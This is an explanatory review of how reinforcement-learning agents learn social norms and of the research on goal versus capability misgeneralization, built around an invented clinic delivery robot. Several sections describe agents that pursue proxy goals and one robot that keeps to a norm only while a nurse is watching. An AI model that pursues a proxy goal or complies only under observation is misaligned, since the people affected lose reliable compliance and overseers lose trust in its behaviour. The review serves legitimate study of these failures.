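# Misread Cues and Wrong Goals in Norm-Following Agents

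## How an agent learns norms alongside a task

A norm-following agent is a robot or computer program that learns to do a job while following the rules of the people around it. A delivery robot in a clinic, for example, has to bring supplies to the right rooms and stay out of any room where a doctor is seeing a patient. Such an agent can follow a rule throughout training and then break it when its surroundings change. One possible cause is a misreading, in which the agent relies on a cue that no longer indicates the fact that matters. Another is a wrong goal, in which the agent learned to pursue something other than the norm and nothing in training revealed the difference. The broken rule looks the same to an onlooker in both cases, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how these agents learn.

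In this field, a *norm* is a rule about what behaviour a community permits, which the community upholds by its reactions. A *sanction* is one such reaction, a penalty or sign of disapproval that follows a violation. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, give the example of a driver who honks at another for bad driving. A norm doesn't physically prevent the behaviour it forbids. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, built simulated cafés, shops and post offices where a newcomer has to work out a hidden local rule and forbidden moves remain physically possible. An agent that leaves by the wrong door still gets out, but a red X then marks it for one step and it loses reward.

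*Reward* is a number that the agent receives after it acts. A *policy* maps each situation the agent might meet to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the total reward over time. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) call this method a recent trend in the design of ethical agents and complain that it has sidelined the philosophical literature.

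If the reward covers only the task, training gives the policy no incentive to follow norms that the task doesn't require. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) trained a simulated robot to fetch batteries from a store. Rewarding it only for fetching them would give it no incentive to pay, so they wrote the store's norms as formal rules (take the item you came for, pay at the register, and take the item before paying). A program checked the robot's conduct against these rules and issued reward accordingly. This approach works when someone can write the rules out. Much of the later work instead uses a *norm model*, a learned component that judges whether an action violates a norm.

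### The combined objective

The simplest way to train for a job and a norm together is to fold both into one number:

total reward = task reward − norm weight × judged violation

The *task reward* is the part of the reward given for completing the job. The *judged violation* is the norm model's output, here from 0 (surely permitted) to 1 (surely a violation). The *norm weight* sets how heavily a violation counts relative to the job.

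Suppose the clinic robot gets a reward of 10 for a delivery and the norm weight is 20. If the norm model scores entry into a certain room at 0.9, entering yields 10 − 18 = −8, so the robot does better to wait outside. If the score is 0.05, entering yields 9, so the robot goes in. Now suppose the delivery is urgent and the reward is 30. At a score of 0.9 the penalty is still 18, but entering yields 12, so the robot enters a room that it has correctly classed as off limits. This is *outbidding*, a violation in which the agent recognizes the norm but the task gain exceeds the penalty.

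A larger norm weight prevents that but causes another problem. At a weight of 1,000, even a faint suspicion of 0.05 carries a penalty of 50, and the robot stops delivering to rooms that are almost certainly empty. The designer has to pick a weight that suits both the value of the job and the reliability of the norm model, and both may change in a new place.

The objective in *NormGym* has the same form, except that it penalizes the agent for being sanctioned rather than for what a model judges to be a violation. The choice of penalty makes no difference in that simulation, because every violation draws a sanction at once. In a real clinic, the person who would object may be absent, so penalizing violations would teach an agent something different from penalizing it for getting caught.

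### Where the norm model comes from

A norm model can learn from labelled text. People mark descriptions of conduct as acceptable or not, and a classifier trained on those labels scores a description of what the agent is about to do. A norm model can also learn from demonstrations, usually by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that gives high scores to the recorded behaviour of people who follow the rules. Or it can learn from sanctions, by predicting which conduct the community will punish. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do this with a classifier trained on a public record of who punished whom and in what circumstances.

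All of these sources give only indirect evidence of norms. A text classifier labels an action only from a description of it. Demonstrations show what people did but not the rule they were following. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle in a simple two-player computer game. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, they argue that demonstrations alone cannot fully reveal the norms behind them. Sanctions can also be ambiguous, since a driver may honk to warn someone rather than to rebuke them.

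### The normative-prior agents

An early and well-documented system of this kind comes from Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*. Their norm model was a text classifier that some of the same researchers had trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name labels each action as good or bad. The classifier reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text it had not trained on. "Prior" here means that the model had learned about good conduct beforehand and learned nothing about norms from the new task.

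The agents played small text games that listed the available commands at each step. A bare command such as "aid" gives a classifier little information, so crowd workers had written three longer paraphrases of each command. The program picked one paraphrase at random, and the classifier returned two scores for it, one for "normative" and one for "non-normative".

The researchers then tried three ways of combining those scores with the game's reward, none of which used the plain subtraction given above. The first agent, GG-pos, multiplied its game reward by the "normative" score. GG-mix multiplied it by the "normative" score minus the "non-normative" one, so an act with a higher "non-normative" score could turn a gain into a loss. GG-shaped left the reward unchanged and used a technique called policy shaping, which multiplied the policy's preference for each available action by the same difference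 and then drew an action from the re-ranked list. The researchers had expected problems from simply adding rewards, because a sum is hard to tune and can produce a policy that neither behaves well nor completes the task.

In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It can question an informant politely and persuade the robber to surrender, or it can beat the informant and shoot the robber, which takes fewer steps. All the agents learned to collect the maximum reward. The agent trained on game reward alone, without a norm model, settled on the shorter, violent route. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the nonviolent route, and GG-shaped preferred it less consistently.

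The ranking reversed in Clerk World. The agent is a post office worker who earns reward by stamping forms, and each time it stops to help a customer or ask a colleague something, it loses the reward for one form. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone. GG-shaped helped far more often but earned only about 40% of the highest game score observed. The researchers suggest that the norm signal was too small to make up for the lost forms. Multiplying the norm score by the game reward probably made this worse, since helping earns no game reward and the product is therefore zero. Clerk World is also a slightly odd test of norms, because ignoring a customer there is unhelpful but breaks no rule.

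The classifier was the weak part. When the researchers trained GG-mix in Superhero World on each set of paraphrases separately, two sets produced a strongly norm-abiding agent. With the third set, the classifier misclassified some actions, and the agent mixed good conduct with bad, even though the game and its rules stayed the same and only the wording changed. On average, the classifier scored paraphrases of "shoot robbers" as somewhat more normative than non-normative, and it gave "go south" a higher non-normative score than "beat informant". An agent that faithfully follows such a classifier will misbehave for reasons unrelated to the goal it was built to pursue.

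### What followed

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) moved from these tiny worlds to 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*. They annotated the games' source code, over 400,000 lines, so that the games could report each immoral act and its severity. Their agent subtracts 10 from the estimated value of any action that a language model classifies as immoral, a penalty large enough to effectively ban the action.

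Without a judge, the agent's immorality score averaged 3.13 per episode. With the learned judge it averaged 1.90, and with a perfect judge, which read the annotations directly, 0.13. Most of the remaining misconduct therefore came from the learned judge's mistakes, and this judge got only 63.4% of a hard set of moral test questions right. Progress through the games barely fell, from 3.68% of the available score without a judge to 3.64% with the learned one. This is weak evidence that good conduct doesn't reduce progress, because none of these agents got far enough for the task to conflict strongly with the norm.

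One of their comparisons bears on outbidding. They also tried a milder intervention, with the same perfect judge, that took 0.5 off the reward for each immoral act. This agent's immorality score was 1.26, about ten times that of the agent with the ban. The two versions differ in both the size of the penalty and where it enters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, misjudgement is unlikely to explain the misconduct, because the judge was never wrong.

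*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) continues this line of work directly. It leaves a trained agent unchanged and blends its action probabilities with those of a set of ethical classifiers only when the agent acts. The classifiers average 88.8% accuracy, much better than the earlier ones. The trade-off between compliance and score is also clearer. On ten text games, the agent without the classifiers scored 29.67 points and committed violations at 162% of the rate of an agent that moves at random. An even blend reduced violations to the random agent's level and the score to 15.6 points. An older method, which applies the penalty during training, did nearly as well on violations (about 106%) and scored 27.65 points. The newer method's main advantage is that it doesn't require retraining the agent.

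Other designs change what the judge returns. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a framework with a separate judge for each moral value and a formula that combines their rewards with the task reward. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the judge returns the obligation that the agent violated and the fact about the situation that gave rise to it, so the agent doesn't have to guess that fact from a numerical penalty.

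### MORAL: weighing learned norms against a job

In the normative-prior agents, someone had to set the balance between norm and task by hand. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent learn this balance too. Its method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn a separate reward function from each demonstrator's demonstrations. It then adds these to the task reward, each with its own weight. To find the weights, it repeatedly asks which of two stretches of the agent's behaviour is better and shifts the weights towards values that would explain the answer.

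The simpler of the two test worlds is a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The task reward depends only on time spent at the extinguisher, and the agent learns the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved an average of 5.76 of the six people and still fought the fire for much of the episode. A rival method that learned everything from comparisons saved about as many people, but after 1,000 comparisons its firefighting score was less than a third of the agent's. Programs supplied both the demonstrations and the answers to the comparisons, so the results do not show how well the method works with real people, who are less consistent.

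In the second world, the agent delivers packages and can also help people or clean dirty tiles. The grid contains vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent gets no explicit reward for leaving them intact, but the demonstrators all tried to step around them, and the learned rewards reflected this. When the researchers asked for more emphasis on delivery, the agents broke more vases, because the delivery reward doesn't account for them.

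That looks like outbidding, and a further experiment supports the reading. The researchers removed the delivery reward and always preferred whichever behaviour broke more vases. Breakage still fell during training. Both learned rewards penalised broken vases, so no weighting of the two could favour breaking them. The learned rewards evidently included the vase norm, and the delivery reward could outweigh it. The researchers also found that their learned rewards worked less well when used to train a fresh agent, and concluded that such rewards are tied to the situations that came up while they were being learned. This leaves a little doubt, because an agent hurrying between deliveries may encounter situations where the learned penalty for breaking a vase is less accurate.

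### The clinic robot in a new wing

The clinic robot is an invented example, kept simple so that the reader can follow all the facts. Its norm is not to enter a room that is in use. It trained in the old wing, where a red lamp over each door was on exactly when the room was in use. A nurse at the corridor desk reprimanded the robot whenever it entered a room in use. By the end of training, it made its deliveries and stayed out of those rooms while they were in use.

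The clinic then sends the robot to a new wing. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent was trained in and those it now faces. The new wing has no corridor desk, and the electrician has not connected the lamps, so they stay dark whether or not anyone is inside. Within a day the robot has entered several rooms during appointments.

The lamp had been a *spurious cue*, a feature that accompanied the fact that matters without being that fact. It does not follow that the lamp explains what went wrong. At least five accounts fit the story so far:

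- The robot cannot see or steer properly in the new wing. The doors are glass, perhaps, and its sensors miss them, so that it rolls into rooms it was trying to pass.
- It takes a dark lamp to mean an empty room. It is still keeping out of rooms in use, as far as it can tell, and it is mistaken about which ones those are.
- It was only ever avoiding lit lamps. Whether anyone was in the room never came into it, and with no lamps lit there is nothing left to avoid.
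- It was avoiding reprimands. In the old wing that meant staying out of occupied rooms, because the nurse could see the doors. Here nobody is watching.
- The delivery outbid the norm. The robot can tell from the voices behind the door that the room is in use, but appointments in this wing run long, and a late delivery now costs it more than the penalty for going in.

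## What counts as a capability failure and what as a wrong goal

Only one of the five accounts of the clinic robot, the one with the glass doors, involves a lost skill. In the other four, the robot steers well and makes its deliveries but goes where it shouldn't. *Capability misgeneralization* is a failure in which an agent no longer acts competently after a shift. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent fails after a shift by acting competently towards something other than the *intended objective*, which is what its designers wanted it to pursue. The two standard definitions spell out "competently" differently, so they classify some agents in opposite ways, including some versions of the clinic robot.

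Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an early statement of the distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They imagined an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so that reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might reliably go to either the doors or the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it has kept its skill at mazes but is using it for the wrong goal. Reaching something red is then a *proxy*, an objective that agreed with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

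Hubinger and colleagues also used the term *behavioural objective* for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize. They noted that even a bottle cap has one, since it perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They were mainly concerned with learned systems that search internally for actions that score well on some stored objective. The later definitions drop that condition, so an agent can have a wrong goal, in the sense used here, however its network works inside.

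In a short note, *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) suggested treating robustness as two quantities, capability and alignment, because an agent can keep one and lose the other in a new situation. Mikulik acknowledged that neither quantity had an obvious measure. The two definitions from 2022 are attempts to provide such measures.

### Low reward from a goal-directed path

The plainest example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable spots, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. They had learned to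 head right as a proxy for reaching the coin, at least in the part of the agent that chooses actions. When an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, the researchers counted a capability failure rather than a wrong goal.

Their definition, in words, is that an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To make "appears" precise, they borrowed a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper distinguishes two ways to describe a system that acts. An *agent* description names an objective and predicts that the system will do whatever serves it. A *device* description gives a fixed rule from inputs to actions. Both fit a thermostat about equally well ("keep the room near the set temperature", or "heat when the room is colder than the set temperature"). For a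 program that plays the board game Go well, "it wants to win" is short, whereas the rule that produces its moves is an enormous list of numbers.

The calculation starts from a trajectory, written τ, which is the record of what the system met and what it did. It compares two probabilities:

agent mixture(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over all the objectives R on a list

device mixture(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over all the devices d on a list

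Here P(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce this trajectory, and prior(R) is the weight given to R before anyone observes the system. The device terms work the same way. On this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and the agent mixture is larger than the device mixture, on average over the trajectories it produces in the new environment. The larger P(τ | R) × prior(R) is, the more likely R is to be the behavioural objective, the goal the agent pursues.

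Because agents make mistakes, the calculation assumes that an agent takes a best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and it averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A move that isn't best for a goal therefore makes that goal less likely but doesn't rule it out. The calculation similarly allows for devices that depart from their rule.

### The gridworld calculation

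Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. The list of objectives had one entry for reaching each accessible square and one for the true goal, all weighted equally. A device could sense only whether the square ahead of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The researchers then scripted four kinds of path and scored each. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of a path's probability, so a lower score means a more likely path. For example, a path with a probability of 1 in 100 scores 4.6.

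| Path | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the training position, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old position is the wrong-goal case. Its scores differ by 15.9, so it is about 8 million (e^15.9) times more likely under the agent mixture. The device hypothesis fits this path poorly because a device that senses only the next cell can't tell one stretch of empty floor from another, so it has no rule for when to turn. The path also misses the real goal, so its reward is low and it meets both conditions of the definition. The path that finds the goal wherever it lies looks just as goal-directed,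 but the definition excludes it because its reward is high.

The random path imitates a policy that memorized one route. It wanders for 50 steps unless it crosses that route, which it then follows to the end. The device mixture is ahead by only 3 points, and both scores are very poor. Orseau and colleagues had found the same with 100 random moves, which scored 144.11 as an agent and 141.64 as a device. Because random movement follows neither a goal nor a rule, a "device" verdict here means little more than that no goal on the list explains the path.

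The calculation also tolerates a fair amount of clumsiness. One of Orseau and colleagues' test paths took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the calculation still classified it as an agent's (72.04 against 83.53).

This shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but not that trained policies fall into clear cases, because the gridworld paths were scripted and the researchers didn't compute the mixtures for CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later used a simpler check, reporting how much reward an agent would have earned if the proxy had been the real goal. A high figure combined with low true reward suggests that the agent competently pursued the proxy. This check requires identifying the proxy first. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the researchers found it hard to define one, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying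 instead.

### Adding a test of ability

The other standard definition comes from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, build it from two simpler notions. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording a language model's prompt or giving a network a little extra training. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does that task well, with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when three things hold in the test setting:

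- The model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition doesn't depend on reward, so it also covers systems that didn't learn by reinforcement. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3, each with exactly two unknowns that the model had to ask about. Given 6 + 2, the model first asked "What's 6?" and then answered 8. It could evidently do the sum, but its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

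The experiment they discuss at greatest length is closer to norms, because the agent learned how to behave by following someone else. In a simulated three-dimensional world, 32 metres square and containing obstacles, the agent had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know at the start and that changed randomly between episodes. It received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting an incorrect one. During training, the world sometimes contained a partner, a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the right order and might vanish partway through, after which the agent had to carry on from memory. The agent got no reward for following the partner, although its training included a side task of predicting where the partner was. It learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

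The researchers then tested two changes separately. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is capability misgeneralization. In the other test, they kept its view normal but replaced the partner with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next and never dropped out. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly. Over 100 random seeds, it scored far worse than a random policy. Standing still or wandering about would usually have earned 0 or 1.

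In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress that the agent kept following the anti-expert even though its observations included its past reward, which was negative. They would have liked it to follow the anti-expert to the first couple of spheres, notice the negative reward, and then start exploring on its own.

It is less clear that this example passes Shah and colleagues' own test of ability. They don't report tuning the agent. The capabilities they list for it are navigating the environment and imitating another agent, and neither amounts to working out an order from rewards alone. The agent may have practised that, though, since its partner was sometimes absent in training. They also argue that the agent could in principle easily realize its mistake, but an agent can receive information without being able to use it. A wrong goal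 is a reasonable reading, and evidence that the agent could work out the order from rewards after tuning would support it much more strongly.

### Where the two definitions disagree

Shah and colleagues point out how their definition differs from that of Langosco and colleagues. If a model isn't capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, Shah and colleagues call the failure one of capability, however purposeful the model looks. Langosco and colleagues have no such condition. The two definitions can therefore give different classifications for an agent that acts coherently but can no longer recognize its intended target. Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with such an agent, which "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and competently goes to the wrong place. It has a wrong goal by their definition, but by Shah and colleagues' definition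 it has a capability failure if quick tuning wouldn't get it to recognize the coin.

The CoinRun results could reflect either a wrong goal or a capability failure. The coin lay at the end of every training level, so an agent could earn full reward without learning to pick out coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes, and also tried making the coin invisible. The agents earned almost the same reward as when it was visible, which suggests that they had only been bumping into misplaced coins by accident. An agent would behave this way if it saw the coin but was indifferent to it, or if it couldn't tell the coin from the scenery. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence on them. Agents trained on levels with varied coin positions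 do learn to collect the coin, but that doesn't show what the original agent could do after a little tuning.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) also define goal misgeneralization without a test of ability, in a formal paper called *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. The clinic's old wing was ambiguous in this sense. A lamp was on exactly when its room was in use, so the best policy for "deliver, and keep out of rooms in use" was also the best for "deliver, and keep out of rooms with lit lamps". An agent goal-misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training objective in the training situations, but in new situations is optimal for some other objective and very poor by the original. They prove that if a training method may return any agent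 that behaves optimally in an ambiguous environment, it may return one that fails in this way. Requiring optimal behaviour is useful for proving a theorem, but few real robots would meet that requirement, and the agent on the 66-step path to the balloon would not.

The term "goal misgeneralization" is also commonly used more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with the moved coin as its example, describes it as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. A robot that misreads a dark lamp has also drawn an incorrect general lesson, so this description doesn't distinguish a misreading from a wrong goal.

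Capability failures are even harder to distinguish from wrong goals in agents that set their own intermediate targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the distinction as one between how well an agent reaches its targets and whether those targets are good. It notes that judging a target depends partly on capability, because the agent has to work out whether and how it could reach it. An agent with a false estimate of what it can reach will choose bad targets, and correcting that estimate reduces both kinds of failure.

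### The clinic robot under both definitions

Both definitions assume that the reward, or whatever else scores the agent, reflects what the designers wanted. The clinic robot's score can be its delivery reward minus a penalty for each occupied room it enters. The penalty should count actual entries, because a score based on reprimands or on a norm model that relies on lamps would stay high in the new wing even if the robot interrupted appointments all day. That wing has no nurse to reprimand the robot, and the norm model would classify every room there as permitted.

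The robot that believes a dark lamp means an empty room and the robot that only ever avoided lit lamps behave identically in the new wing. Both drive efficiently to their destinations and into occupied rooms. Because their score is low but their paths are plainly directed at something, both have a wrong goal under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues' definition also considers what the robot could do after quick tuning. If it has a microphone that picks up voices behind the door, engineers could perhaps tune it to keep out, so it again has a wrong goal. If its only relevant sensor is a camera pointed at the lamp, no amount of quick tuning will help, so this is a capability failure. With either set of sensors, both robots get the same label, so neither definition distinguishes the mistaken robot from the indifferent one.

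The same classifications apply to the robot that was avoiding reprimands. But if the training program had computed the penalty from the nurse's reprimands instead of the entries themselves, the robot would be pursuing exactly what its reward measured, and the mistake would lie in the reward. Langosco and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, reward misspecification, in which an agent behaves badly but still scores well on the reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on it.

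Outbidding falls outside both definitions for a similar reason. The urgent delivery earns more reward than the penalty takes away, so the robot's total score is high and its behaviour is consistent with the objective it trained on. If the clinic never wanted that trade, its engineers set the norm weight too low.

In the glass-door case, if the robot keeps colliding with things and loses its way, its path won't look directed, and both definitions count this as a capability failure. But suppose the robot makes most of its deliveries and only occasionally rolls through a door it failed to detect. Its path would still look much more like an agent's than a device's, as the roundabout path to the balloon did. If its score is low enough, Langosco and colleagues' definition then classifies this as a wrong goal, which seems incorrect for a robot that was trying to pass the room and couldn't see the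 door. The test of ability classifies this case correctly, provided that the sensors really can't register glass. This is a good reason to want such a test for norms in particular, because whether an action is permitted often depends on facts that are hard to perceive.

### The choice of prior

Langosco and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. How much the prior matters depends on how strongly the evidence favors an agent. In the gridworld, the wrong-goal path was 8 million times more likely if an agent produced it than if a non-agent did, with a prior that covered at most about 400 objectives. To cancel that margin, the prior would have to be spread over some 3 billion objectives, assuming that only one of them explained the path, and no sensible list for a 20-by-20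 grid is that long. A robot with cameras and microphones could have that many, because its objective could depend on anything it senses, and just 32 yes-or-no features can combine in over 4 billion ways. Each further step that fits a goal but not a simple rule widens the margin, so the prior should matter less after a month of deliveries than after one delivery.

Longer observation can't help if the right objective isn't on the list. Orseau and colleagues tested a system that turned whenever it met a wall. The calculation classed it firmly as a device (20.09 against 45.55 as an agent), although they remark that one might be tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. But the only goals on their list were four coloured balloons, so the calculation didn't include an agent that avoids walls. Likewise, every objective in the later gridworld was a square to reach. Many norms, including the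 clinic's, are prohibitions. To use the calculation on norm-following agents, researchers would have to add avoidance objectives to the list and then decide how much weight each deserves against a simple rule such as "turn back at a red light".

A list can also be too broad. If it includes "do exactly what this robot does", that entry fits every path perfectly, as with the bottle cap. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* described a less extreme case, in which robots plan by searching through possible movements and often fail in new places because the search is too weak. An observer who assumed that the search was perfect would conclude that the robot wanted the poor result it got. The commenter didn't think this was a reason to give up the distinction, because people usually have more evidence than raw behaviour. For example, they can fine-tune the system and see what changes.

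### What counts as quick tuning

Shah and colleagues build this test into their definition, which they call provisional. They call the question of what quick tuning can achieve "thorny", but they work through a toy case where the answer is clear. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, by scoring each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It learns a weight for each of these three features from Alice's past choices. Many different weights fit those choices, and the assistant happens to learn weights that give high scores to expensive night flights, which Alice dislikes. Tuning here means changing the three weights, so the assistant is capable of booking the cheap daytime flight she wants, and its failure is goal misgeneralization. It is not capable of finding the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them and tuning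 can't add one.

The flight assistant keeps what it can perceive separate from what it prefers, but a neural network usually doesn't, and the same small adjustment may change either. Suppose the clinic robot's microphone has been on all along, but the network learned to ignore it because the lamps were enough to show which rooms were in use. Engineers play it 200 recordings from outside the doors, labelled "in use" or "empty", and after an hour of extra training it stays out of occupied rooms. Strictly by the definition, the robot was capable from the start and had the wrong goal. Yet the extra training may have taught it to recognize voices. A robot that could already tell which rooms were in use, and only needed to give that fact more weight, would have passed the same test. Quick tuning can therefore give an agent a perception it lacked, which the definition would then count as one it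 already had.

The phrase "relative to learning from scratch" gives a scale but no threshold. Another commenter under *2-D Robustness* proposed a related measurement: infer the objective from the agent's behaviour in the new setting, train a fresh system on that objective, and count the training steps it needs to match the original agent. This would at least replace "quickly" with a number. Engineers could similarly count how many examples the clinic robot needs before it keeps out of occupied rooms, and compare that with how many a fresh network needs. If the two numbers are close, and the engineers tuned the robot properly, it almost certainly lacked the ability. If the robot needs far fewer examples, the result is harder to interpret, because a network with some general hearing can learn a new sound from very few examples.

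## Whether a learned norm belongs to the agent's beliefs or to its goal

The standard definitions don't separate the mistaken robot, which takes a dark lamp to mean an empty room, from the indifferent robot, which only ever avoided lit lamps. The argument for separating them turns on how each robot uses the lamp:

1. The clinic wanted the robot to stay out of rooms in use. The lamps mattered only as a sign of that.
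2. A robot can rely on a lamp in two ways. It can use the lamp as evidence of whether the room is in use, or it can treat a lit lamp as the thing to avoid.
3. A robot that uses the lamp as evidence still aims at what the clinic wanted. When it enters an occupied room with a dark lamp, it has a false belief about that room.
4. A robot that avoids lit lamps for their own sake aims at something else, which matched the norm in the old wing and doesn't match it in the new one.
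5. Reliance on a spurious cue is therefore a wrong goal only if the cue is what the agent avoids or seeks. If the cue is evidence, the failure is a misreading.

In this report, a *belief* is an agent's internal estimate of how things are, which it uses to make decisions and can revise in light of new information. A *goal* is what those decisions serve, given the estimates. Neither term implies that the agent has a mind.

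Premise 2 is the doubtful one because it assumes that a trained system has one of these arrangements or the other. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests how the two would differ. On its account, goals combine with new knowledge about the world to guide behaviour, which is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps will start to stretch. Suppose both clinic robots can take in messages, and the clinic tells them the new lamps aren't connected. The mistaken robot should stop trusting the lamps and listen for voices instead. The message gives the indifferent robot no reason to change, because the lamps are still unlit.

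In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers corrected an agent's beliefs more directly. Their agents spent 30 hours on a virtual island and kept notes in memory files, and some of them then did worse on set tasks than agents that had never been there. One agent had noted, falsely, that towers must be thrown rather than placed. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent's score for building a tall tower rose significantly. The task had not changed, so the fault was in the agent's belief, not its goal. Belief and goal were easy to separate because the task was given to the agent and its beliefs were stored in a text file. A clinic robot that stores everything it learned in the weights of one neural network has no such file to edit.

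Shah and colleagues, by contrast, count image classifiers that rely on spurious cues as cases of goal misgeneralization in an appendix to their paper. One classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, so they describe its goal as detecting rulers. Another learned from pictures in which only the wolves had snow around them, and they describe its goal as detecting snow. They can describe the goals this way because a classifier only issues labels. A classifier that takes snow as evidence of a wolf gives the same labels as one that simply reports snow, and it has no other behaviour that could distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues accept that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in classifiers. They think the distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment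 works and the goal to understanding the reward. The mistaken robot is wrong about how the new wing works, so on this rough correspondence its failure is closer to one of capability, even though it drives as well as ever.

There is some reason, theoretical rather than experimental, to expect training to produce indifferent robots. An agent that uses a cue as evidence has to work out each time what the cue implies about the thing that matters. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training can do this reasoning in advance by making the cue itself the agent's objective, which they call pre-computation. Their extreme example is a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to realize that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain needs no such calculation. This shortcut depends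 on a stable link between the cue and the thing that matters, and in the old wing that link was perfect.

### Mistakes about the room and mistakes about the rule

A robot that aims to comply can be wrong about the rule as well as about the room. Suppose it aims to follow whatever rule the clinic has, and it has concluded from training that the rule is "keep out when the lamp is lit". In the new wing, it detects voices behind a door whose lamp is unlit, correctly judges that the room is in use, and goes in. It is right about the facts but wrong about the content of the norm, that is, which rooms are off limits. The lamp is part of the rule it believes the clinic has. The robot doesn't use the lamp as evidence that someone is inside, and it doesn't avoid lit lamps for their own sake.

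Lawyers similarly distinguish mistakes of fact from mistakes of law. A traveller who carries cocaine through customs in a bag, thinking it is sugar, makes a mistake of fact. One who knows it is cocaine but thinks the country allows it makes a mistake of law. Courts often accept an honest mistake of fact as a defence but rarely accept a mistake of law. A common justification is that excusing ignorance of the law would give people less reason to learn it. That justification doesn't depend on what the traveller intended, so the difference in treatment doesn't carry over to robots. Either traveller may be a law-abiding person who would have left the bag at home with better information. A smuggler who knows both what the bag contains and what the law forbids is more like the robot whose urgent delivery outweighs the norm.

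An agent can also know both the facts and the norm without aiming to comply. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways for the intended objective to enter a trained system. Training may adjust the system's own objective until it matches the intended one, which they call internalization. Alternatively, the system may learn what the intended objective is, as a fact about its surroundings, and pursue something else. For example, the clinic robot that avoids reprimands may have learned exactly which rooms are off limits in order to predict when the nurse would object, but it has no use for that knowledge in a wing with no nurse.

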